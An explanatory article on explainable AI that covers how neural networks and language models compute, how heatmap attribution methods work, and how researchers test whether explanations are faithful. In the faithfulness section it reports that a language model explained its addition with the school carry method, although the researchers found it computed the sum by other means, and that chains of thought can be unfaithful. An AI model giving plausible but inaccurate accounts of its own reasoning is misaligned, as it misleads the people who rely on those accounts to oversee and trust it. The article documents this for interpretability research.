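# Heatmaps, search traces and rationales: what explanations of opaque AI models show of their internal state

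## Opaque models, their internal state, and ways of explaining them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. A doctor may want to know why a program marked a scan as suspicious, and a loan applicant why a program rated the loan as risky. Neither can find out by reading the program, because developers train today's most capable AI systems on examples instead of writing rules for them. Training produces a very large collection of numbers.

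Three familiar kinds of explanation are heatmaps, search traces and rationales. A heatmap colours the parts of an image or text that contributed most to the output. A search trace lists the moves or states that a program considered, with the value it assigned to each. A rationale gives reasons in words, either as a passage picked from the input or as text that a model writes. Each covers a selected stage of the process that leads from input to output and beyond, and whether seeing that stage tells the reader what the model was doing is a separate question.

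### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. For a photograph, the input numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

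Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is often a rule that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, a, is an activation. The activations of one layer are the input of the next, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each of the labels "dog", "wolf" and "cat".

During training, an algorithm sets the network's weights by measuring its error on each batch of examples and adjusting the weights to reduce it. Programmers don't specify the patterns the network learns to detect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image model may detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into more complex patterns such as faces or objects.

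A language model does the same kind of computation for text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network holds a list of numbers for each token in the text so far and updates that list layer by layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as a plain sum, which in simplified notation is:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

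The list h(ℓ) represents one token after layer ℓ. The term A(ℓ) comes from the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and F(ℓ) comes from a part that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes.

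### The internal state of three systems

The internal state of a system is all the intermediate values it holds while it computes an output. For an image classifier, this means the activations of every layer for a given image. The internal state does not include the weights, because they stay the same from one image to the next.

A game program can have a much larger internal state. AlphaZero, built by the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a neural network combined with a search. For chess, the network takes in the position as 119 eight-by-eight grids of numbers. It returns a probability for each possible move and a single value that estimates how the game will end. The search uses these outputs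 to grow a tree of possible future positions. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) lists four numbers that the program stores on each branch: the visit count, the total value, the mean value and the selection probability. In match play, AlphaZero makes the move with the most visits. Its internal state therefore includes the whole tree as well as the network's activations for the positions it evaluated. In chess it searched about 80,000 positions per second, and in its matches against the program Stockfish it had a minute per move, enough for nearly five million positions.

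A language model's internal state consists of the activations at every layer for every token, together with the text the model has written so far, because that text goes back in as input. The written part matters most in models that produce a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before the answer and then uses to compute it. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats these tokens as an important part of the process that produces the final answer.

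Activations can represent a concept that the input doesn't name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They had it complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly gave Austin. The sentence did not contain the word "Texas", but the researchers found activations that represented Texas. When they replaced these with the activations for California, the model gave Sacramento.

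### Why recording every number is not enough

A developer can save every value described so far to a file. A model is opaque if a person still cannot follow how it works from those values.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) develops the idea using the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. In Zednik's example, a bank teller can operate a program that estimates loan risk while knowing only what kind of data goes in and which output to pass on, but an engineer who has to repair the program needs to know the variables in between.

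The recorded values are of little help to the engineer, partly because they interact. The effect of one weight depends on many others, so nobody can tell what it contributes from its value alone. Also, the patterns a network learns often do not correspond to individual weights, and knowing those patterns would explain more than knowing the weights. Zednik observes that developers, who usually do have the values, are often the first to call for further explanation. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its own models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

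### Explanations after the fact

One response to opaque models is to build models that people can understand from the start. The other is to explain a model that already exists, which is called post-hoc explanation. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) took the second approach in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* because AlphaZero already existed. They add that the best-performing designs are often not the easiest to interpret.

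A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a separate procedure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) stresses that the explanation is therefore an output of the explanation method, not of the model, so it may not match what the model computed. A rationale that a language model writes about its own answer is a partial exception, because the same network produces it, though in later passes than the ones that produced the answer.

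Explanations also differ in scope. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call an explanation local if it concerns a single output and global if it concerns the model's logic as a whole. Suppose a heatmap indicates that a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf" because of the snow in the background, an example from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). This local explanation gives good reason to suspect that the classifier will mislabel other snowy scenes, but confirming that requires tests on other photographs. A global method would address the model's general behaviour, for instance by fitting a small decision tree that imitates the model across many inputs. Heatmaps, search traces and rationales are normally local.

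### One decision in five stages

It helps to divide the making of a decision into stages and to ask which of them an explanation covers.

| Stage | What it contains | Familiar explanation that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | The image, board position or text, as numbers | Heatmap; rationale selected from the input |
| 2. Intermediate representations | Activations that stand for things the input may not mention | None of the three |
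| 3. Weighing of options | Competing answers or moves and their relative strength | Search trace, if the program searches |
| 4. Output | The label, move or token | None; this is what the others explain |
| 5. Later justification | Reasons that follow the output | Written rationale |

The stages classify the parts of a computation, but they need not occur strictly one after another. Inside a network, the second and third can take place in the same layers.

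A medical case from Lindsey and colleagues serves as an example for all five. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should check for. The model's answer was "visual disturbances".

To find out what happened in between, the researchers built a second network that approximates the first with more readable parts, and traced which parts influenced which. The words of the description (stage 1) activated representations of pregnancy, blood pressure and the other findings. Together these activated representations of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure (stage 2). The description never uses the word "preeclampsia". Pregnancy contributed most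 to this step, followed by blood pressure. At the same time, representations of rival diagnoses became active, mainly disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts (stage 3). The representation of preeclampsia was stronger, and it activated representations of symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis, including the one in the answer (stage 4). The model then wrote a rationale that named preeclampsia and described visual disturbances as a warning sign of a severe form (stage 5).

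The researchers tested the intermediate step in this account by suppressing the preeclampsia representations in the original model. Its most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom that fits the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia representations helped cause the original answer. The diagram is still only a partial account of the computation, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe the case as a textbook one and report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

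A heatmap over the case description could colour the words about pregnancy and the blood pressure reading, but not "preeclampsia", because that word does not appear in the description. Some methods use activations to compute the heatmap, but the result still marks parts of the input. This decision has no search trace, because the model built no search tree and represented the rival diagnoses only as activations. AlphaZero does keep its alternatives in a tree, with numbers attached, so a trace can show a large part of its third stage. But the values in that tree come from a network, and the trace does not include the activations behind them. McGrath and colleagues examined those activations separately and recovered many human chess concepts from them.

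A chain of thought belongs in more than one row of the table because each of its tokens is the output of one pass and part of the input to the next. The model writes it before the answer, so it can influence the answer, whereas a rationale written afterwards cannot.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In the medical case, the model's rationale matched what the researchers found inside it, but the same model's explanation of how it added two numbers did not. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the network they found two parallel paths. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92, while the other determined that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together, these results gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then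 add the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from how it learned to add.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The account of carrying the 1 is highly plausible but unfaithful. *State over Tokens* likewise argues that chains of thought can sometimes be read as logical steps towards the answer but do not faithfully explain the computation behind it.

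Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but does not match that reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, since anyone who knew what a faithful explanation looked like would already understand the model. Testing whether an explanation helps its users does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the model when the heatmap looked sensible and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached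 its output.

They also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for a given model and task or a given kind of input, than to ask whether it is faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input where it doesn't match the model.

Even a highly faithful explanation can describe one stage accurately and leave out the others. A heatmap of the medical description could rank pregnancy first and blood pressure second, just as the researchers' tracing did, without showing whether the two mattered separately or only in combination. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out this limit of heatmaps. The heatmap also would not show that the model had represented preeclampsia, or that gallbladder disease had been the alternative.

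## How heatmaps are computed

How a heatmap is computed determines whether it can show that two findings mattered only in combination. An attribution method takes one number that the model produced, usually the score of one label, and gives each part of the input a single number for its contribution to it. A plotting program then turns these contributions into colours.

Below, S(x) is the score for one label, x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the input, and φᵢ is the attribution of input i. The same photograph therefore has one heatmap for "wolf" and another for "dog". Researchers published the main methods between 2013 and 2020, mostly for image classifiers, and many heatmaps for current language models use adapted versions of them. The methods define "contributed" differently, so two of them can colour the same image differently even when both are correctly computed.

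### The plain gradient

The gradient is the list of derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ. Each is the rate at which the score would change if xᵢ alone changed slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to adjust the weights during training, can also compute all these derivatives in one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from linear models. If S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three derivatives, so they took the largest and ignored its sign:

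φ(pixel) = max(|∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green|, |∂S/∂blue|)

A pixel is bright in this map if changing it slightly would raise or lower the score a lot. The user doesn't need a baseline but has to choose the score. Simonyan and colleagues used the label's raw score, because the label's probability can also rise when the scores of other labels fall.

The gradient can be zero for an input that the score depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example S(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient method attributes none of the score to x, although the score would be 0 if x were 0. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* states more generally that a gradient explains a change in the prediction, not the prediction itself.

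### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no derivatives. The user covers part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the score falls:

φ(patch) = S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct label for each position. Low values, drawn in blue, mark important regions. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

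The user chooses the size of the patch, the distance it moves each time and what to fill it with. A small patch may leave enough of an object visible for the model to recognise it, while a large one gives a coarse map. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixels instead of plain grey. Moving a 50-pixel square in steps of 10 pixels over an image 224 pixels wide and high takes 324 runs of the network, whereas the gradient takes one backward pass.

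### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line, as if the photograph were fading in from black, and averages the gradient along the way:

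φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly S(x) − S(x′) and to use more points if they don't.

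Completeness lets a user treat attributions as shares of the network's score. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of one molecule's score, and all other pairs for −3%. Users can also interpret an attribution's sign. For a network that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina, the researchers drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The lesions had green edges and red interiors, which the researchers took to mean that the network relied on the boundary of a lesion.

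The attributions explain the difference between two scores, so they depend on the baseline as much as on the input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. For images they use black, though they note that random noise would also qualify. For text they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the network, with zeros. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels never receive any credit, even if the model recognised a black cat by them. A white baseline would do the same to white pixels.

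Sundararajan and colleagues also argued for the method from axioms, such as the requirement that an input with no effect on the function must get zero. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that only integrated gradients satisfies the axioms, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that four other sets of axioms each uniquely identify integrated gradients within a class of methods that use a baseline. None of these proofs determines which baseline to use.

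### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which are image networks whose layers slide small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that keeps the layout of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined the feature maps of one layer into a single heatmap. They first gave each feature map Mₖ a weight, which is the average derivative of the label's score over the Z cells of the grid:

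wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂Mₖ(i, j)

Then they added up the weighted feature maps and replaced negative results with zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖMₖ(i, j))

In two well-known networks, Grad-CAM produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph, so the heatmaps look like soft blobs. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covered only the cat and the map for "dog" only the dog. An older gradient-based method gave nearly the same map for both labels. The blobs were too coarse to show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied them by a detailed pixel map, which brought out the stripes.

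The user chooses a layer instead of a baseline. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, because later layers lose the layout of the image. They also found that maps from earlier layers separated the labels less well. Red usually means strong support for the label, but in a single illustration Selvaraju and colleagues mark evidence in red on their own maps and in blue on the occlusion maps beside them. The formula removes negative values, so an uncoloured region may be neutral or may count against the label.

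### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a way of breaking a classifier's decision down into contributions from single pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its share Rⱼ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. *Combining 3D skeleton data and deep convolutional neural network for balance assessment* gives the basic rule for the amount that passes from j to i:

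Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically its activation times the connecting weight, and zⱼ is the sum of all such contributions. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a share of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The share of a neuron that fed several others is the sum of what it receives from each. Each neuron's whole share is passed back, so the shares in every layer add up to the original score. *What is relevant in a text document?* uses this principle to score the words of a text for or against a topic.

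The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and zⱼ is close to zero. A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the two neurons in the example would receive 3/5 and 1/5, and the remaining fifth would go to neither. The user has to choose a rule for each type of layer. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used this rule with ε = 1 for the final layers and a different one for the convolutional layers. Its heatmaps showed pixels that counted towards the label in red and pixels that counted against it in blue.

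LRP has no explicit baseline, but Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that it is equivalent to DeepLIFT, a baseline method, with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also criticize LRP for giving different attributions to two small networks that produce the same output for every input. This is a defect if a heatmap should describe how outputs depend on inputs, but if it should describe the process inside the network, different heatmaps might well be appropriate for networks that compute the same thing in different ways.

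### LIME

LIME explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise: words for a text, or patches of similar pixels for an image. They then make many copies with random parts removed, run the model on each copy and fit a weighted sum to the results:

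g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises the weighted squared difference between g and the model's score. A copy at distance D from the original has weight exp(−D²/σ²), so copies that resemble the original count for more, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions.

In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME marks "sneeze" and "headache" in green, as support for the prediction, and "no fatigue" in red, as evidence against it. The user chooses how to divide the input, the width σ, how many copies to run and how many parts to show. For one image network, each explanation took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes. Some behaviour cannot appear in the result. For example, removing patches will not reveal that a model labels sepia-toned photographs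 "retro", because no single patch is responsible for the label.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the parts of the input. The calculation adds the parts one at a time, notes how much the score changes when part i arrives, and averages that change over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [S(T with i) − S(T)]

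The sum runs over every set T of other parts, and |T| is the number of parts in T. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only this one has all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the score, absent parts get zero, and a part's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes more.

Computing S(T) requires scoring an input with parts missing, which most models cannot do. Lundberg and Lee define S(T) as the average score the model would give if only the parts in T were known. A program can estimate that average by filling the gaps with values from other examples or with each part's average value. The total to divide among the parts is then the difference between this input's score and the model's average score, so the typical input serves as the baseline. Filling the gaps can create inputs unlike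 anything in the training data, such as a patient with a child's age and an adult's medical history.

The number of orders is out of reach for images, since a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of fit as LIME with a different weight for each copy:

weight = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

Here k is the number of parts present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With four parts, a copy with one or three parts present has a weight of 0.25, and a copy with two has 0.125. LIME gives the most weight to nearly complete copies, while Kernel SHAP weights nearly empty copies as heavily as nearly complete ones. Kernel SHAP's weights make the coefficients Shapley values.

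Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even when the baseline is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, the smaller number, which limits the result, while Shapley values split the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. They concede that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

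### Two functions that most methods cannot tell apart

The functions f = x₁x₂ and h = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 both go from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). The function f stays at 0 unless both x₁ and x₂ are nonzero, whereas in h each variable adds 1/2 on its own.

The derivatives of f are (x₂, x₁) and those of h are (x₁, x₂). At the input, both pairs equal (1, 1). On the straight path from the baseline, x₁ and x₂ both equal α, so every derivative also equals α and averages 0.5 over the path. Integrated gradients are therefore (0.5, 0.5) for both functions.

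An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the output over the two possible orders of the inputs. In f, an input adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In h, it adds 0.5 in either order, so its value is also 0.5. Occlusion, which here means setting one input to zero, lowers f from 1 to 0 but h only from 1 to 0.5.

| Method | Attributions for f = x₁x₂ | Attributions for h = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 |
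|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The first three methods cannot distinguish a model that needs both inputs together from one that adds them up. Occlusion can, because the two drops for f add up to 2, although the whole change from the baseline was only 1. But readers can only notice this if they see the numbers. Plotting software often scales colours to the largest value in the map, so both functions produce two equally bright squares.

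LIME's result depends on σ. If the fit uses each of the four combinations of present and missing inputs once, the coefficients for h are always 0.5, while those for f are 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), or about 0.73 for σ = 1. As σ grows, the coefficients for f approach 0.5, where LIME cannot distinguish f from h, and as σ shrinks, they approach 1, where LIME agrees with occlusion.

Occlusion can fail when inputs are redundant. For max(x₁, x₂) at the same input, removing either number alone leaves the output at 1, so both get an attribution of zero, although removing both would change the output to 0. Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5) here too.

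Second derivatives also distinguish f from h. Differentiating with respect to x₁ and then x₂ gives 1 for f and 0 for h. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives in heatmaps for language models, along with a measure of the information lost when a token is masked. But a heatmap shows only one score per token, and merging several numbers into one can hide the difference again. For example, the second derivatives that involve x₁ are (0, 1) for f and (1, 0) for h, and both pairs add up to 1.

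### Attention maps

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, already compute numbers that look like attributions. In each layer, the attention part assigns every token a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much information the token takes from each position. Drawing these weights over the text gives an attention map.

The trouble is that positions stop corresponding to words. After a few layers, the activations at each position already contain information from many tokens, so a high weight on position 5 does not mean that the fifth word mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the weights back to the input with a method called attention rollout. They average the weights over a layer's attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights, to get a table W. Because each layer also carries forward what was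 already at a position, they mix W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for "keep what is there", and multiply the results for all layers:

rollout = (0.5W + 0.5I) for the last layer × … × (0.5W + 0.5I) for the first

If the final position gets 0.4 of its information from position B, and B got 0.5 of its own from the first word, that route contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the first word's score. Rollout adds up the contributions of all such routes. In a small test model, its scores matched the effect of blanking out words better than the last layer's raw attention weights did.

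In rollout, the user chooses which layer to start from and how to combine the heads. The colour shows less than in the other methods, because rollout estimates where information came from but not which answer it favoured. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout produces the same heatmap whichever label has the highest score. Models that write text need a further correction because each token can attend only to earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the text.

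### Heatmaps for generated text

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each token of a language model's answer as a separate classification over the vocabulary, with its own scores for the prompt tokens and the answer tokens written so far. A prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 100 therefore give 100 heatmaps, the first covering 500 tokens and the last 599. Sundararajan and colleagues had already computed a separate map for each output token of a translation system in 2017. In their map for the German "morgen", most of the attribution went to the English "morning".

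The user first has to choose a target, which can be one token, a phrase or the whole response, because few readers want a separate heatmap for every token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers three targets for gradient maps of a single step: the score of one possible next token, the full set of probabilities, or the model's uncertainty. These maps need not agree, because a word in the prompt could make the model more certain without raising the score of the token it picked.

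Next comes the baseline, which for a prompt usually means masking. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes the procedure for models that reason before they answer. The user picks the prompt tokens to explain, and the program makes a second copy of the prompt in which a neutral marker replaces each of them. It runs the model on both prompts with the same stored response and compares the scores of the target phrase:

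ΔS = S(original prompt) − S(masked prompt)

The method divides this difference among the masked tokens, and some tokens may get negative shares. Because the response stays fixed, the map is about how probable the prompt made this particular text. It does not show what the model would have written from the masked prompt.

A gradient method gives a separate attribution to each number in the list that represents a token, and a program adds these up to colour the token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that start from masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. It uses integrated gradients to make a map for each step. A positive score means that a prompt token pushes the model towards its completion, and a negative score means that the token pushes the model away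 from that completion.

*AtMan* (2023) estimates that LIME and Shapley values need several hundred thousand model runs per explanation, which is impractical for a large language model. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, and researchers have adapted its rules to transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions applied the rules only inside the attention parts and omitted the parts that process each token separately. An attention-aware version in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) multiplies each input value by a gradient, with altered derivatives at the attention layers and a few other layers. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses such a version to find which parts of a long prompt matter when a language model designs algorithms.

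Many users can reach a model only through a service that returns text but no probabilities or activations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a separate network on the model's prompts and responses to judge how well their sentences fit together. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the response. Rezaee and colleagues call this observational rather than causal, meaning that the highlighted sentences usually go with such a response. That association is weaker evidence than a change in the model's own score.

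In a reasoning model, a word in the prompt can influence the answer directly or through the chain of thought. A heatmap of direct effects alone may highlight mostly the model's own reasoning and little of the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore starts with a table of each token's direct contributions to every later token, then uses it to trace indirect contributions. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores larger units of the reasoning by their effect on the probability of later units. The number of runs this requires grows only in proportion to the number of units.

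### Models that read images and text

A model that describes a photograph turns the image into a grid of visual tokens and places them alongside the text tokens. Each generated word can then have its own heatmap over the image.

One simple way to compute a heatmap is to reuse the model's last step, which converts activations into a score for each word in the vocabulary. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) describes applying this step to the activations of each visual token in a chosen layer and reading off the score of the generated word. For the word "dog", the heatmap highlights patches whose activations point towards "dog". This measures how well a patch matches the word, which is not quite the same as how much the patch influenced the model's choice of it.

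Earlier words can distort such maps. When the model writes "ball" in "a dog with a ball", its activations also carry information about the dog, so the map for "ball" may highlight the dog as well. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) introduced a correction, and *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) describes its steps. The program makes a raw map for every word, combines the maps of earlier words according to their relevance to the current one, subtracts the result from the current word's map and filters out isolated specks. Without the correction, words such as "with" and even full stops produced very strong colours.

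*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how much each image patch adds directly to the score of the generated word. A transformer's final activations are a running total to which every layer adds. The attention outputs in that total are themselves sums over earlier tokens, so the program can pick out the terms that come from each patch, convert them into a score for the word and discard negative results. The run that produced the answer already provides these terms, so the map needs no extra run. The map leaves out the rest of the total, which does not divide neatly among patches. Gong and colleagues accept that their maps may not be the most faithful available, but they wanted speed because they use the maps during training to reward the model for relying on the relevant part of the image.

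Gong and colleagues include the chain of thought by multiplying the attention weights from the image to the reasoning by those from the reasoning to the answer. If an image patch has a weight of 0.3 for a reasoning token, and that token has a weight of 0.5 for the answer, the patch gets 0.15 through that token. They then add the maps for all the answer's tokens into one picture without rescaling them first, so a preposition with little weight on the image barely affects the result.

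## Whether heatmaps reflect the model's computation

Nobody can tell by looking at a heatmap whether it reflects the model's computation, so researchers test it in other ways. If it does, the map should change when the network's weights change, and covering the parts of the image that the map marks as brightest should change the network's output. Researchers can also build a network that cannot use some part of the image and check whether the map leaves that part blank.

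### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, block by block from the output to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. Erasing everything their largest network, Inception v3, had learned took 17 steps. A heatmap that still looks the same after the last step cannot reflect what the network learned.

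The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same throughout. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to bring out details such as the tiger cat's stripes.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation between the original and the new map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they ignored the signs, it stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. The outline remains because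 integrated gradients multiply the averaged gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline the photograph is visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real relation between images and labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. Gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and a person could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation. An edge detector, which uses a fixed formula to mark sharp changes in brightness and involves no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

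These tests have problems of their own. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets an excellent score. A common measure of the similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny, and a tiny value counts as a pass. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why they do so well.

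Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether trained or randomised, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one common network design, the network's scores for 1,000 labels were still correlated with the original scores, because connections that skip the layer carried the old activations past it.

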